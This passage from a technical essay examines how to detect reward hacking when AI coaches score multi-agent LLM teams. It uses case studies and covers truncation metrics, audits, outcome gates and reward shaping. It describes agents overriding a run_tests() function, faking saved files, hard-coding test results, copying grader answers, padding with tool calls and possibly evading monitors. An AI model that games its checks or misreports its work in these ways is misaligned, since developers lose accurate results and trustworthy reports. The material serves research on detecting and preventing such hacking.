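The cut-off also distorts the average reply length. Suppose half of an agent's replies would run to 2,000 tokens and half to 6,000. With a 4,000-token limit, the measured average is 3,000, and it doesn't change if the long replies would instead run to 9,000. The share of replies that hit the limit would show how many are too long, but Li and colleagues chart only the averages.

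When the Code Executor calls a tool, the coach checks whether its program has the right format and solves the problem, so a turn with working code should score well. MAPPA adds up an agent's scores, so an extra turn can also raise the agent's total. A higher tool-call rate could therefore mean that the agent was solving problems better or collecting more scores.

The evidence that these runs went well is their accuracy, not the behavioural metrics. The paper charts the metrics only for mathematics, so readers cannot tell whether the proposed check would have worked for the data-science run, in which coach scores and success appeared to diverge.

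### Why length changes without reward hacking

Response length often changes in reinforcement learning even when the only reward is for a correct answer. One cause is how some algorithms average over tokens. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, GRPO divides each reply's contribution by its length. If two correct replies of 100 and 400 tokens both have an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in the short reply and 0.0025 in the long one. Training therefore favours short correct replies. It also favours long wrong replies, because their tokens are each penalised less than those of short wrong replies. As a result, replies tend to get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low.

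The effect is mild in GRPO, where positive and negative examples roughly balance, and stronger in the variant GSPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same bias but finds similar trends in performance after correcting for it. A team's replies can thus get shorter because the team is improving, and it is easy to mistake the effect for the cause.

An overall average can also obscure which responses are getting longer. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early and a late stage of GRPO training on 100 school-level mathematics problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct answers stayed at 212. The difference is small, and a sample of 100 problems contains few wrong answers, but the result suggests tracking the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately.

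If every attempt at a question is correct, GRPO assigns each an advantage of zero, so the question provides no training signal. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that replies to such questions still got longer. It attributes this to hard problems, which teach the model to write words such as "wait" and "however" that tend to start another stretch of reasoning. The same weights answer the easy questions, so the model writes these words there too. In a coached team, longer replies on classification tasks could likewise come from rewards for regression tasks.

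Whether length grows or shrinks depends heavily on the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), training on outcomes alone shortened replies almost to nothing, as the model learned to answer without reasoning. With a process reward and no length penalty, replies grew without limit. When a length penalty was added to the process reward, length stayed stable and accuracy improved. Excess length can itself be a problem, since *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that a method that discouraged it often also improved performance.

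### A video-editing agent that stopped finishing its work

Zhao and colleagues provide a much better test of behavioural metrics, because they recorded behaviour, process rewards and outcomes for the same agent. They trained a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit film trailers with a command line and eight tools for inspecting video and sound. There were four types of task:

- In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots that belong in a given stretch of the trailer.
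- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order.
- In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends.
- In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions, and renders the result.

The training set had 716 tasks from 43 films, and the test set had 81 tasks from six other films.

The outcome score, from 0 to 1, depends on the files the agent delivers. For Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, a program compares the agent's answer with the released trailer. In Rough Cut, a similar program contributes 40% of the score, and most of the rest comes from a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That judge alone scores Fine Cut. The coach, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rates each turn −1, 0 or 1, and the average of three such ratings is the process reward. Because the coach and the judge are separate models, an agent that fools the coach does not automatically get a high outcome score, although two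 Gemini models may share some biases.

Training combined the two signals in the advantage of turn $t$ in attempt $i$:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The outcome term $A_i^{\text{out}}$ compares the attempt's outcome with those of other attempts at the same task. The process term $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the coach's rating of turn $t$ with its ratings of turn $t$ in those other attempts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the coach's ratings count.

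Zhao and colleagues compared three settings over 50 updates. In the outcome-only run, $\lambda$ was zero. In the fixed-weight run, it was 0.5 throughout. The decayed-weight run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, and then reduced the weight at update $u$ according to

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u - 20}{10}\right)^3 \qquad \text{for } 20 < u < 30$$

The weight is already down to 0.0625 at update 25 and is zero from update 30 onwards.

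With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome score fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the outcome score on training tasks averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 for outcome-only training and 0.394 for the decayed weight. Overfitting can't explain a decline on the training tasks.

The table shows how the final agents did on the test tasks, with four attempts at each. Tool calls per turn are calculated from the two rows above.

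| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Tool calls per turn | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Truncation rate | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Images received per attempt | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
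| Characters of reasoning per turn | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Turns with a self-correction phrase | 17.7% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

Late in training, the fixed-weight agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of turns or context before producing a result. An attempt that delivers no file scores zero.

The coach's instructions may explain why. They award 1 for new information relevant to the task and 0 for routine file operations, and a valid output file earns nothing by itself. Another look at the footage could therefore score higher than submitting the work. The instructions penalise repetition only when the agent issues exactly the same command and gets the same output in three consecutive turns, so an agent could avoid the penalty by changing the command slightly. This happened without the summed scores that give MAPPA's agents a reason to take extra turns.

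The agent may have kept its editing skill. If every truncated attempt scored zero, the attempts that finished averaged about 0.60, well above the overall score of any run. That average is an upper limit, since some truncated attempts may have left a usable file and scored above zero. It may also overstate the agent's skill, since the agent may have finished mainly the easier tasks.

The next table breaks down the results by type of task. Each cell gives the outcome score followed by the average number of turns.

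| Score / turns | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 / 22.3 | 0.821 / 34.8 | 0.482 / 70.4 | 0.804 / 31.6 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 / 15.3 | 0.500 / 32.3 | about 0.46 / 84.6 | 0.552 / 52.5 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 / 21.8 | 0.356 / 37.7 | 0.276 / 85.1 | 0.348 / 54.3 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 / 87.2 | 0.201 / 65.4 | 0.239 / 84.9 | 0.293 / 75.7 |

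On Content Selection, the fixed-weight agent scored 0.482, far below the untrained model and barely above the 0.478 it would have scored by selecting every clip. This result meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with the untrained model as the base policy. The overall score does not meet it, because the agent's 0.334 is higher than the untrained model's 0.284. On Fine Cut, where even the untrained agent takes nearly 90 turns, the fixed-weight agent did better than the agent trained only on outcomes.

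Decaying the weight produced the best overall score, but most of its advantage over outcome-only training comes from Fine Cut. Across the other three types, the unweighted averages are 0.568 with decay and 0.559 with outcome-only training. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro alone grades Fine Cut, some of the gain there could reflect preferences it shares with the coach. Each setting was also trained only once. Zhao and colleagues chose when to decay the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run's outcomes declined, so a developer without outcome scores would have to guess the timing.

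### Which metric would have caught the failure

A check on response length per turn would have flagged the wrong run. The decayed-weight agent, which did best, wrote 36% more reasoning per turn than the fixed-weight agent and used the most self-correction phrases, such as "let me re-check". Length per attempt is only slightly better as a check. Multiplying reasoning per turn by the number of turns gives roughly 63,000 characters for the fixed weight, 59,000 for the decayed weight and 28,000 for outcome-only training, so an alarm would have flagged the best run along with the failing one.

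Compared with outcome-only training, tool calls rose 3.2-fold in the fixed-weight run, but they also nearly doubled in the best run, from 52 to 100. A developer who saw that second rise could not have known from it whether the agent was working more thoroughly or wasting effort. Counting calls per turn would have shown only a 1.7-fold rise in the fixed-weight run, because that agent also took 1.8 times as many turns as the outcome-only agent.

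Truncation separated the runs best. Of 324 test attempts per run, about 143 hit a limit with the fixed weight, 20 with the decayed weight, and one with outcome-only training. The gap would be visible even in 24 attempts, the size of MAPPA's data-science test, where a developer could expect about 11 truncated attempts in the failing fixed-weight run and probably none in the outcome-only run.

Truncation works well here because an agent that delivers nothing has failed, so the truncation rate comes close to measuring success itself. It is a much weaker guide to the quality of finished work. The best agent had a higher truncation rate than the untrained one, and the worst agent in the study had a rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues trained that agent differently, without rewards, by having it imitate a copy of the original model that received suggestions at every turn. Its outcome score fell to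 0.044. Truncation gave no warning of this, but the agent's reasoning shrank to 59 characters per turn and its tool calls dropped to 19.3 per attempt, both clear signs of trouble.

The change in turn count also varied by task. On Narrative Sequencing, the fixed-weight agent went from 15.3 turns before training to 84.6 after, while on Fine Cut it took slightly fewer turns than before. Someone monitoring only Fine Cut would have missed the increase.

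The truncation and tool-call figures describe the final agents, so they don't show whether either metric changed before the outcome score fell. A metric that changes only after the score falls can help explain the failure, but it changes too late to help prevent it.

### Redundant and unused tool calls

The number of tool calls would be more informative if developers could separate useful calls from useless ones. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. In 82.8% of the attempts, the agent made at least one call that it could have skipped or merged with a neighbouring one, and 68.0% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. *CARE-PO* collected these attempts to diagnose the problem, not to train on them, so a high level of waste can be normal for a model and does not show that a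 coach caused it. Waste can also lead directly to truncation, because an agent that starts repeating a call near the end of an attempt often continues until it hits the limit and never answers.

Rewards can add to this waste. Zhang's survey of training methods for agent teams describes "tool-spam", in which agents make many redundant calls because each successful call earns a reward. Calls can also multiply without such a reward. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer does not penalise unnecessary calls as long as the answer is right. An agent may also repeat calls to satisfy a judge. In an example from *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), the judge looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, and an agent can satisfy it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

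Simple programs can detect some of this. *Lean4AgenticRL* checks for consecutive repetitions and for commands that do nothing. *Spurious Tool Use* has a small language model label each call as necessary or unnecessary, depending on whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. These labels cover more cases, but they are also a model's judgments and can be wrong.

An agent can also make a reasonable tool call and then ignore the result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking. The agent earns a high reward because its calls are well formed and its answers are correct, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Their paper, *Proof-of-Use*, studies agents that search for information, where this is harder to notice than in agents that use code or calculators.

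One of their metrics measures how evenly an agent uses its tools. If $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and there are $K$ tools, the normalised entropy is

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

The normalized entropy of an agent's tool calls is 1 when it uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent with an additional tool and rewarded it for correct format and correct answers. The retrained agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found. If the remaining 2.2% went to a third tool, the entropy would be about 0.22. Low entropy is only a hint of reward hacking, since one tool may be the best for most questions.

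In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's result with the single word "content". The original research agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. An agent trained with their method noted that the result contained nothing relevant and said it would try another tool. They print only one example but report that the pattern was consistent.

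During training, their method applies a similar test to the agent's stated view of whether a search result was helpful. If the agent says yes, the training program replaces the evidence it cited with unrelated text and measures how the probability of "yes" changes. If that probability drops from $q = 0.9$ to $q' = 0.3$, the agent receives a reward of $q - q' = 0.6$. An agent that says yes regardless of the evidence receives no reward, because its probability of "yes" doesn't change.

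Developers could run the same kind of test on a coached team without using it as a reward. For instance, they could replace the Code Executor's result with a wrong number and see whether the Verifier's answer changes. If the Verifier can solve the problem alone, it may be right to ignore the number, so the test is most informative on problems the Verifier usually gets wrong without help.

### A monitoring protocol

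Before training starts, developers should run the team several times on a fixed set of tasks and record each metric's average and spread, along with the share of replies and attempts that hit each limit. If they have ground truth for even some of the tasks, they can also train a comparison team on outcomes alone. Its metrics show how behaviour changes without the coach. In the video-editing study, outcome-only training reduced tool calls from 61.4 to 52.2 per attempt, which makes the fixed-weight agent's 165.8 look even more unusual.

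During training, response length and tool-call rate should be reported both per action and per attempt, separately for each agent and type of task. Where results are known, successful and failed attempts should also be reported separately. Hard tasks need more tool calls and fail more often, so comparing successes with failures across different tasks can make tool calls look harmful when they are not. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, avoids this by comparing passed and failed attempts at the same task and then weighting every task equally.

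A similar comparison can show whether longer replies are useful. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts several answers to one question by length and compares the accuracy of the longer half with that of the shorter half. If the longer half is more accurate, growth in reply length on that question is probably not padding.

The metrics mean more in combination than alone. The table lists some combinations, what could cause them, and what to examine.

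| Change during training | Possible causes | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Coach score, tool calls and truncation all rise | Agents gather evidence instead of finishing | The last turns of truncated attempts |
| Tool calls rise, truncation stays low | Better use of tools, or calls made only for show | Whether replacing a tool's result changes the answer |
| Replies shorten and fewer hit the limit | Agents have learned to fit the limit | Whether success rises on tasks that never hit it |
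| Replies and tool calls both collapse | Agents guess or give up | Attempts with no tool calls |
| Coach score rises, behaviour stays the same | Better work, or wording the coach overrates | High-scoring replies from before and after the rise |

When a metric shifts, someone should read transcripts, starting with the highest-scoring ones, because training reinforces whatever they contain. In experiments with planted biases, Wang and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring outputs contained the planted feature. They dated the start of hacking to when both this share and the gap between the biased and ordinary scores had passed a threshold. Developers of a real team don't know in advance which feature to look for, but they can check for new ones by comparing high-scoring outputs from different stages of training.

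Developers also need to check often. In five of the six runs where hacking occurred, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 updates of the start. MAPPA's data-science run lasted only 84 updates, so a single check at the end could come too late. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, which could reduce how much developers have to read. If the transcripts look suspicious, developers should pause training and have people check a sample of task results.

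Response length and tool-call rate should never become part of the reward, because agents would then learn to produce whatever values raise it most. According to *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), rewarding agents for fewer tool calls leads them to drop necessary calls along with redundant ones, which lowers accuracy. Length penalties have similar effects. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a penalty changes the advantage of a correct but long answer from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it. Applying the penalty only to correct answers is safer, but *Learning When to Stop* (2025) found that this can still shorten reasoning and reduce accuracy.

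More selective incentives can work. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) penalised redundant tool calls mainly on easier questions. Compared with GRPO, tool calls fell by 18% to 25% and average performance rose by 7% to 10%. *Lean4AgenticRL* subtracts points for useless commands but adds none for avoiding them, so an agent cannot build up a high score that way. Developers may have good reason to use such methods, but they then need a check other than the metric they are training on. MAPPA's length metric already has this problem, because the coach's instructions mention the length limit.

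### Hacks that leave both metrics unchanged

Many of the exploits that work on AI judges barely affect length or tool calls. Adding a 15-token claim of careful revision to a 3,000-token reply lengthens it by 0.5%. Wang and colleagues' planted biases rewarded particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format, which a model can often produce by replacing text instead of adding it. When asked to, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model produced the favoured words in every trial, the blessings in 99%, the self-praise in 95% and the format in 66%. Leaving out an admission that a result is untested can also raise a score, and it makes the reply slightly shorter.

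Other exploits change what a tool call does without necessarily changing the number of calls. A Data Engineer can run a program that prints that it saved X_test.pkl but never saves it. An agent can write expected test results into its code, copy answers from a file meant for the grader, or report accuracy figures it never measured. Some of these shortcuts need fewer calls than honest work, so an agent that uses them may look more efficient.

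A wrong but convincingly argued answer can also be as long as a correct one and follow the same number of tool calls. All three metrics would look normal if a Problem Solver learned to state a false assumption confidently instead of testing it.

Once developers know about an exploit, they can add a check for it, such as counting the sentences in which an agent praises its own work or comparing the file names an agent prints with the files in the workspace. To find exploits they don't yet know about, they have to check whether the team's results are correct.

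## Ways of tying coach scores to the outcome

Correct answers are scarce in the settings where a coach is most useful, so developers must decide how to use the few they have. They can build the answers into the reward, or keep them out of training and use them to audit it. They can also change the coach, hoping to need fewer correct answers.

### How many labelled attempts an audit needs

An audit set is a collection of tasks with known results that neither the coach nor the training program ever sees. Suppose a team succeeds on about 60% of tasks, and its developers want to notice a fall to 50%. If the success rates at two checkpoints are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each checkpoint needs about this many independent attempts:

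$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The required sample is then 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 attempts at each checkpoint. With 24 attempts, the size of MAPPA's data-science test, a real 10-point fall would be statistically significant only about 11% of the time.

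Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If 15% of tasks go from success to failure and 5% go the other way, about 150 tasks are enough, with one attempt per task at each checkpoint. If more tasks change in both directions, with 30% getting worse and 20% getting better, the number needed is back to 385.

Developers with few tasks can have the team attempt each one several times. If the tasks range evenly from ones the team almost never completes to ones it almost always completes, and success falls by about the same amount on all of them, roughly 260 attempts per checkpoint are enough to detect the drop, for instance 13 at each of 20 tasks. But this shows only that the team got worse at those 20 tasks, and it may not have got worse at others.

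Frequent checks need larger samples, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across ten comparisons takes about 650 attempts per checkpoint. If developers use the audit set to pick the best checkpoint, they need fresh tasks to measure how good it is.

The same labels can show whether the coach's scores still agree with the truth. In the debate study, Kenton and colleagues found that a handicapped judge could support nearly the same accuracy as the normal one, provided the solver could reply to the critic. The handicapped judge agreed with the truth less often from the start, but its agreement declined at a similar rate. They suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level of agreement. A coach with mediocre but steady agreement could therefore be safer than one whose agreement starts high and then falls.

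### Second judges and stricter tests

When no labels are left, a judge from another model family can score a sample of the team's work. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) tested a model trained to write mathematical proofs and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also mark the proofs scored by their main judge. The three judges disagreed slightly about accuracy but ranked the training methods in the same order. People who did not know which method had produced each proof then checked a subset of the proofs, including extra cases on which the judges disagreed.

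Reviewing cases on which the judges disagree is an efficient use of human effort, but the sample should also include cases on which they agree, since all the judges may accept the same exploit. Suppose a second judge accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. When the team's success falls from 60% to 50%, the judge's acceptance rate falls from 62% to 55%. Detecting this smaller drop takes about 775 attempts per checkpoint, twice as many as with true labels. If the agents have also learned a trick that makes the judge accept 40% of wrong work, its acceptance rate rises to 65%, and the audit wrongly shows an improvement.

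A program that recomputes results from the delivered files is harder to fool. For the data-science team, such a program could calculate accuracy directly from the submission file and ignore everything the agents printed. It can still miss problems that its designers didn't think to test for.

### When the audit becomes part of the reward

Developers who can detect cheating may want to penalise it during training. *Steering RL Training* benchmarks the benefits and drawbacks of such interventions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and a program could replace that function by defining its own with the same name. Before this training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 updates without any intervention, it successfully exploited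 it in about 79%.

The interventions used a monitor that flagged answers as cheating. In the penalty version, a flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct one earned. Under screening, flagged answers were left out of training. Each version was run three times.

With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The models trained with each method also ended up better at programming than one trained without the loophole. However, screening doesn't discourage related habits. Correct answers that defined their own test function stayed in training, and this habit became more common.

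Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. When the researchers flipped 10% of a perfect monitor's verdicts at random, one of the three runs with penalties still learned to cheat, which brought the average cheating rate to 15%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, but no run penalised by it learned to cheat. A language-model judge was right about half the time. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection because it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, but its false alarms made the model worse at programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two runs out of three.

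Some of these failures result from the size of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is 1, and the monitor misses 10% of cheating answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. A cheating answer then earns 0.1 on average, and an honest answer with a chance $c$ of being correct earns $c - 0.1$. Cheating therefore has the higher average reward on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. A penalty of 1.25 would remove this advantage, but it would also take more from honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags.

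The monitors also became less accurate during training, by about 16 points from start to end in runs where the model learned to cheat. In one run, answers grew unusually long, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to prove that the model was learning to evade its monitor. Still, a model can learn to exploit a check that feeds into its reward, so developers need a second check that is not used in training.

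### Paying for process only when the outcome succeeds

An outcome gate pays the coach's score only if the final result is correct. In Tu and colleagues' version, a judge rates the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the reward for a proof with rating $p$ is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\ p/4) & \text{if the proof is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A model gets no reward for well-presented reasoning that doesn't solve the problem. Tu and colleagues had good reason to worry about such reasoning, because their problems state the claim to be proved, and a model can copy that claim and put invalid steps before it.

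They compared this hard gate with a soft one, which pays a reduced reward for wrong proofs, and with a plain weighted sum.

| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong proofs with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 34.2% |
| Soft | 41.3% | 18.7% |
| Hard | 45.7% | 0.0% |

The comparison supports the idea only weakly. The accuracies correspond to 18, 19 and 21 of the 46 problems left for testing, so the differences could easily be chance. The zero in the last row probably follows from the rule itself, which withholds the score from wrong proofs.

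*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports a clearer success. Its model had learned to collect rewards for good behaviour while its answers got worse. Giving those rewards only when the answer was correct stopped this, and the guide recommends this kind of gate over further adjusting the reward weights.

A gate limits the damage a coach can do. Suppose every success earns between $f$ and 1, and every failure earns 0. A policy's average reward then lies between $f$ times its success rate and its success rate, so a policy that maximises the reward must succeed at least $f$ times as often as the policy with the highest success rate. In Tu and colleagues' scheme, $f$ is 0.7, because a correct proof earns 0.7 even with the lowest rating of 1. If the highest possible success rate is 80%, a policy that fully exploits the judge still succeeds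 at least 56% of the time.

The limit is much weaker if process makes up most of the reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, uses

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{consistent}})$$

Here $R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ measures how well the reasoning matches reference steps. Leaving aside the format term, a correct answer earns between 0.25 and about 1.11, so $f$ is only 0.22. Without the consistency bonus, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with half marks for its steps earns 0.50, while one that succeeds 60% of the time with full marks earns 0.60, so training favours the less successful policy despite the gate. Tu and colleagues' weights reverse the order, giving the more successful policy 0.64 and the other 0.60.

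A gate is also only as reliable as the check it uses. Tu and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a proof is correct, though the model can compare it with a proof written by a person. On DSBench, a submission counts as a success even if its predictions are poor, so gating on success would let poor submissions pass.

The main drawback of a gate for a coached team is that the team no longer learns from failed attempts, which was the appeal of coaching. MAPPA's smaller mathematics team solved 24% of its AIME test problems before training. If the training problems were about as hard, a gate would initially discard roughly three quarters of the coach's scores. A gate would also bring back unfair blame, because a Data Engineer that did everything right would get no reward when the Analyst's script crashed. According to *What Broke & Why*, a gate teaches nothing when the success rate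 is close to zero. The guide suggests training on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

Gating would not stop padding either if each agent's return were still the sum of its scores, because three mediocre turns in a successful attempt would earn more than one excellent turn. Averaging an agent's scores before applying the gate would fix this. Developers can also avoid a permanent gate by reducing the process reward's weight to zero during training, which worked for Zhao and colleagues' video-editing agent.

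### Tracing credit backwards from the result

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the lessons from failed attempts. In their "reward backpropagation", the coach first scores each step without knowing how the attempt ended. Then it learns the result and works backwards from the last step. At each step, it decides how much of the result that step explains and passes the unexplained remainder to the step before. If $p_t$ is the original score of step $t$ and $\Delta_t$ is its share of the result, the final reward is

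$$f_t = \alpha\, p_t + \beta\, \Delta_t \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \approx v(R_T)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the two weights, and $v(R_T)$ is the value of the team's result as a single number. The coach does the subtraction in words rather than numbers. For example, it might write that the Analyst crashed because a file was missing, and that the Data Engineer should have saved it.

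If the missing file makes the result worth −1, the coach might give the Data Engineer −0.9 and the Modeler −0.1 for not noticing that the file was missing. An Analyst that rescued the run by rebuilding the file could receive a large positive share, which would encourage such repairs. A Problem Solver with impressive reasoning but no answer would no longer reliably receive a high reward when the team failed.

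Li and colleagues argue that the method, which they have not tested, resists reward hacking because it ties rewards to real outcomes. The outcome determines the total reward, but the coach still decides how to divide it among the agents. An agent that describes its work persuasively could get more of the credit for a success or less of the blame for a failure.

Requiring the shares to add up to the result causes another problem. In a chain where the team succeeds only if all three agents do, removing any one turns success into failure, so each agent's difference reward is 1 and the total is 3. Forcing the total to 1 makes the agents compete for credit, and an agent can then gain by making a teammate's work look unimportant. When two agents each make a fatal mistake, correcting only one does not change the result, and it is unclear how the coach should divide the blame.

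Developers could test the method on a few hundred stored attempts by replacing one agent's work at a time, rerunning the later agents, and comparing the change in results with the share of credit the coach gave that agent. If the agents' order by effect on results differed from their order by credit, training on the coach's shares would reinforce the wrong actions.

### Paying for progress

Potential-based shaping offers a mathematical guarantee against padding. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards developers can add to a task without changing the best way to do it. Carelessly chosen rewards can change it completely. In a well-known case, an agent on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal and not penalised for moving away. Klassen (2016) covers this case in lecture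 slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The remedy is to pay for changes in the estimated value of the situation. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be the coach's estimate of how promising situation $s$ is. Without discounting, as in MAPPA, the payment for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an attempt with $T$ steps, every estimate except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments telescope:

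$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F_t = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence. The table shows three routes through the same task.

| Route | Estimates | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, end | +0.3, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.2 |
| With an idle turn | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, end | +0.3, 0, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Breaks something, then repairs it | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, end | +0.3, −0.4, +0.4, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.2 |

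An idle turn earns no points, and an agent that causes damage loses points before it gains any for the repair. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus repeated at every step can, by contrast, favour longer attempts. Even a bonus given only once for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best.

Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form never change the best policies, and that any other form can change them in some environment. For this guarantee to hold in tasks that end, the final potential must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, citing Grześ's analysis of such tasks. Otherwise the total reward includes $\Phi(s_T)$, and the agent gets more for ending with work that merely looks good to the coach. The potential may change during training, so developers can improve the coach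 during that time. The rewards cancel exactly only if developers score each situation once and use that score both when the agent enters the situation and when the agent leaves it.

Shaping also needs a true outcome reward. Since the shaping rewards add up to a constant, they give an agent no reason on their own to prefer success to failure. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that, for attempts of fixed length without discounting, the shaped objective equals the true one minus a constant. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so they don't show whether shaping helps in practice.

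Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the theorem to a language model's estimates of progress. They conclude that wrong estimates can slow learning but cannot change the best policy. They tested four sets of potentials on a task with three situations, and the best policy stayed the same each time.

Their figures show that the check left the final potential above zero in at least one case. With every potential set to 1, the value of the best policy went from 0.90 to 0.71, but it would have gone to −0.10 if the final potential had been zero. Not setting the final potential to zero did no harm with the potentials they chose, but a final potential below about −1.7 would have made it better never to finish the task.

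### What shaping does to a team's credit

Shaping also teaches less about individual actions than it seems to. MAPPA credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. If the final result earns $R$, the shaped rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to

$$R - \Phi(s_t)$$

With potential-based shaping, the return after an action is the outcome reward minus the coach's estimate for the situation in which the agent acted. That estimate acts as a baseline because it depends only on the situation. It can make learning less noisy, but every action still gets its credit from the final result. Similarly, Wiewiora (2011) proved that for methods that learn the value of each action, shaping has the same effect as starting with better guesses of those values.

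Developers could instead reward each action only for the change in potential immediately after it. This would separate good actions from bad ones, but the coach's mistakes would count in full, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extended the theorem to several agents, each with its own potential, by proving that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

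A team can have bad equilibria as well as good ones. Suppose the Data Engineer and the Modeler can each use either of two file formats. The team succeeds 80% of the time if both use the first, 60% if both use the second, and never if they mix them. Agreeing on either format is an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by switching alone. Shaping may influence which equilibrium the team learns, but it can't remove the worse one.

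The theorem also requires each agent's rewards to cover the whole attempt, whereas MAPPA adds up only the scores from an agent's own turns. Suppose the potential is 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the Data Engineer and 0.8 after the Modeler. If each agent receives only the changes during its own turns, the Data Engineer earns 0.3, the Modeler earns 0.2, and the Analyst earns the result minus 0.8. If the Data Engineer makes its files look better without improving them, and the coach estimates 0.9 instead of 0.6, the Data Engineer earns 0.6. The Modeler then loses 0.1 when the coach corrects the estimate to 0.8.

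Under this split, an agent still gains nothing from padding, but it does gain from handing over work that looks better than it is. Giving every agent the full series of rewards removes that incentive. However, each agent then receives the team's result minus a baseline, which brings back the problem of identifying which agent was responsible, which the coach was supposed to solve.

### Several coaches, or one with a memory

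Li and colleagues suggest combining coaches from different developers, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. Averaging helps only to the extent that the coaches make different mistakes. If each of $k$ coaches has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

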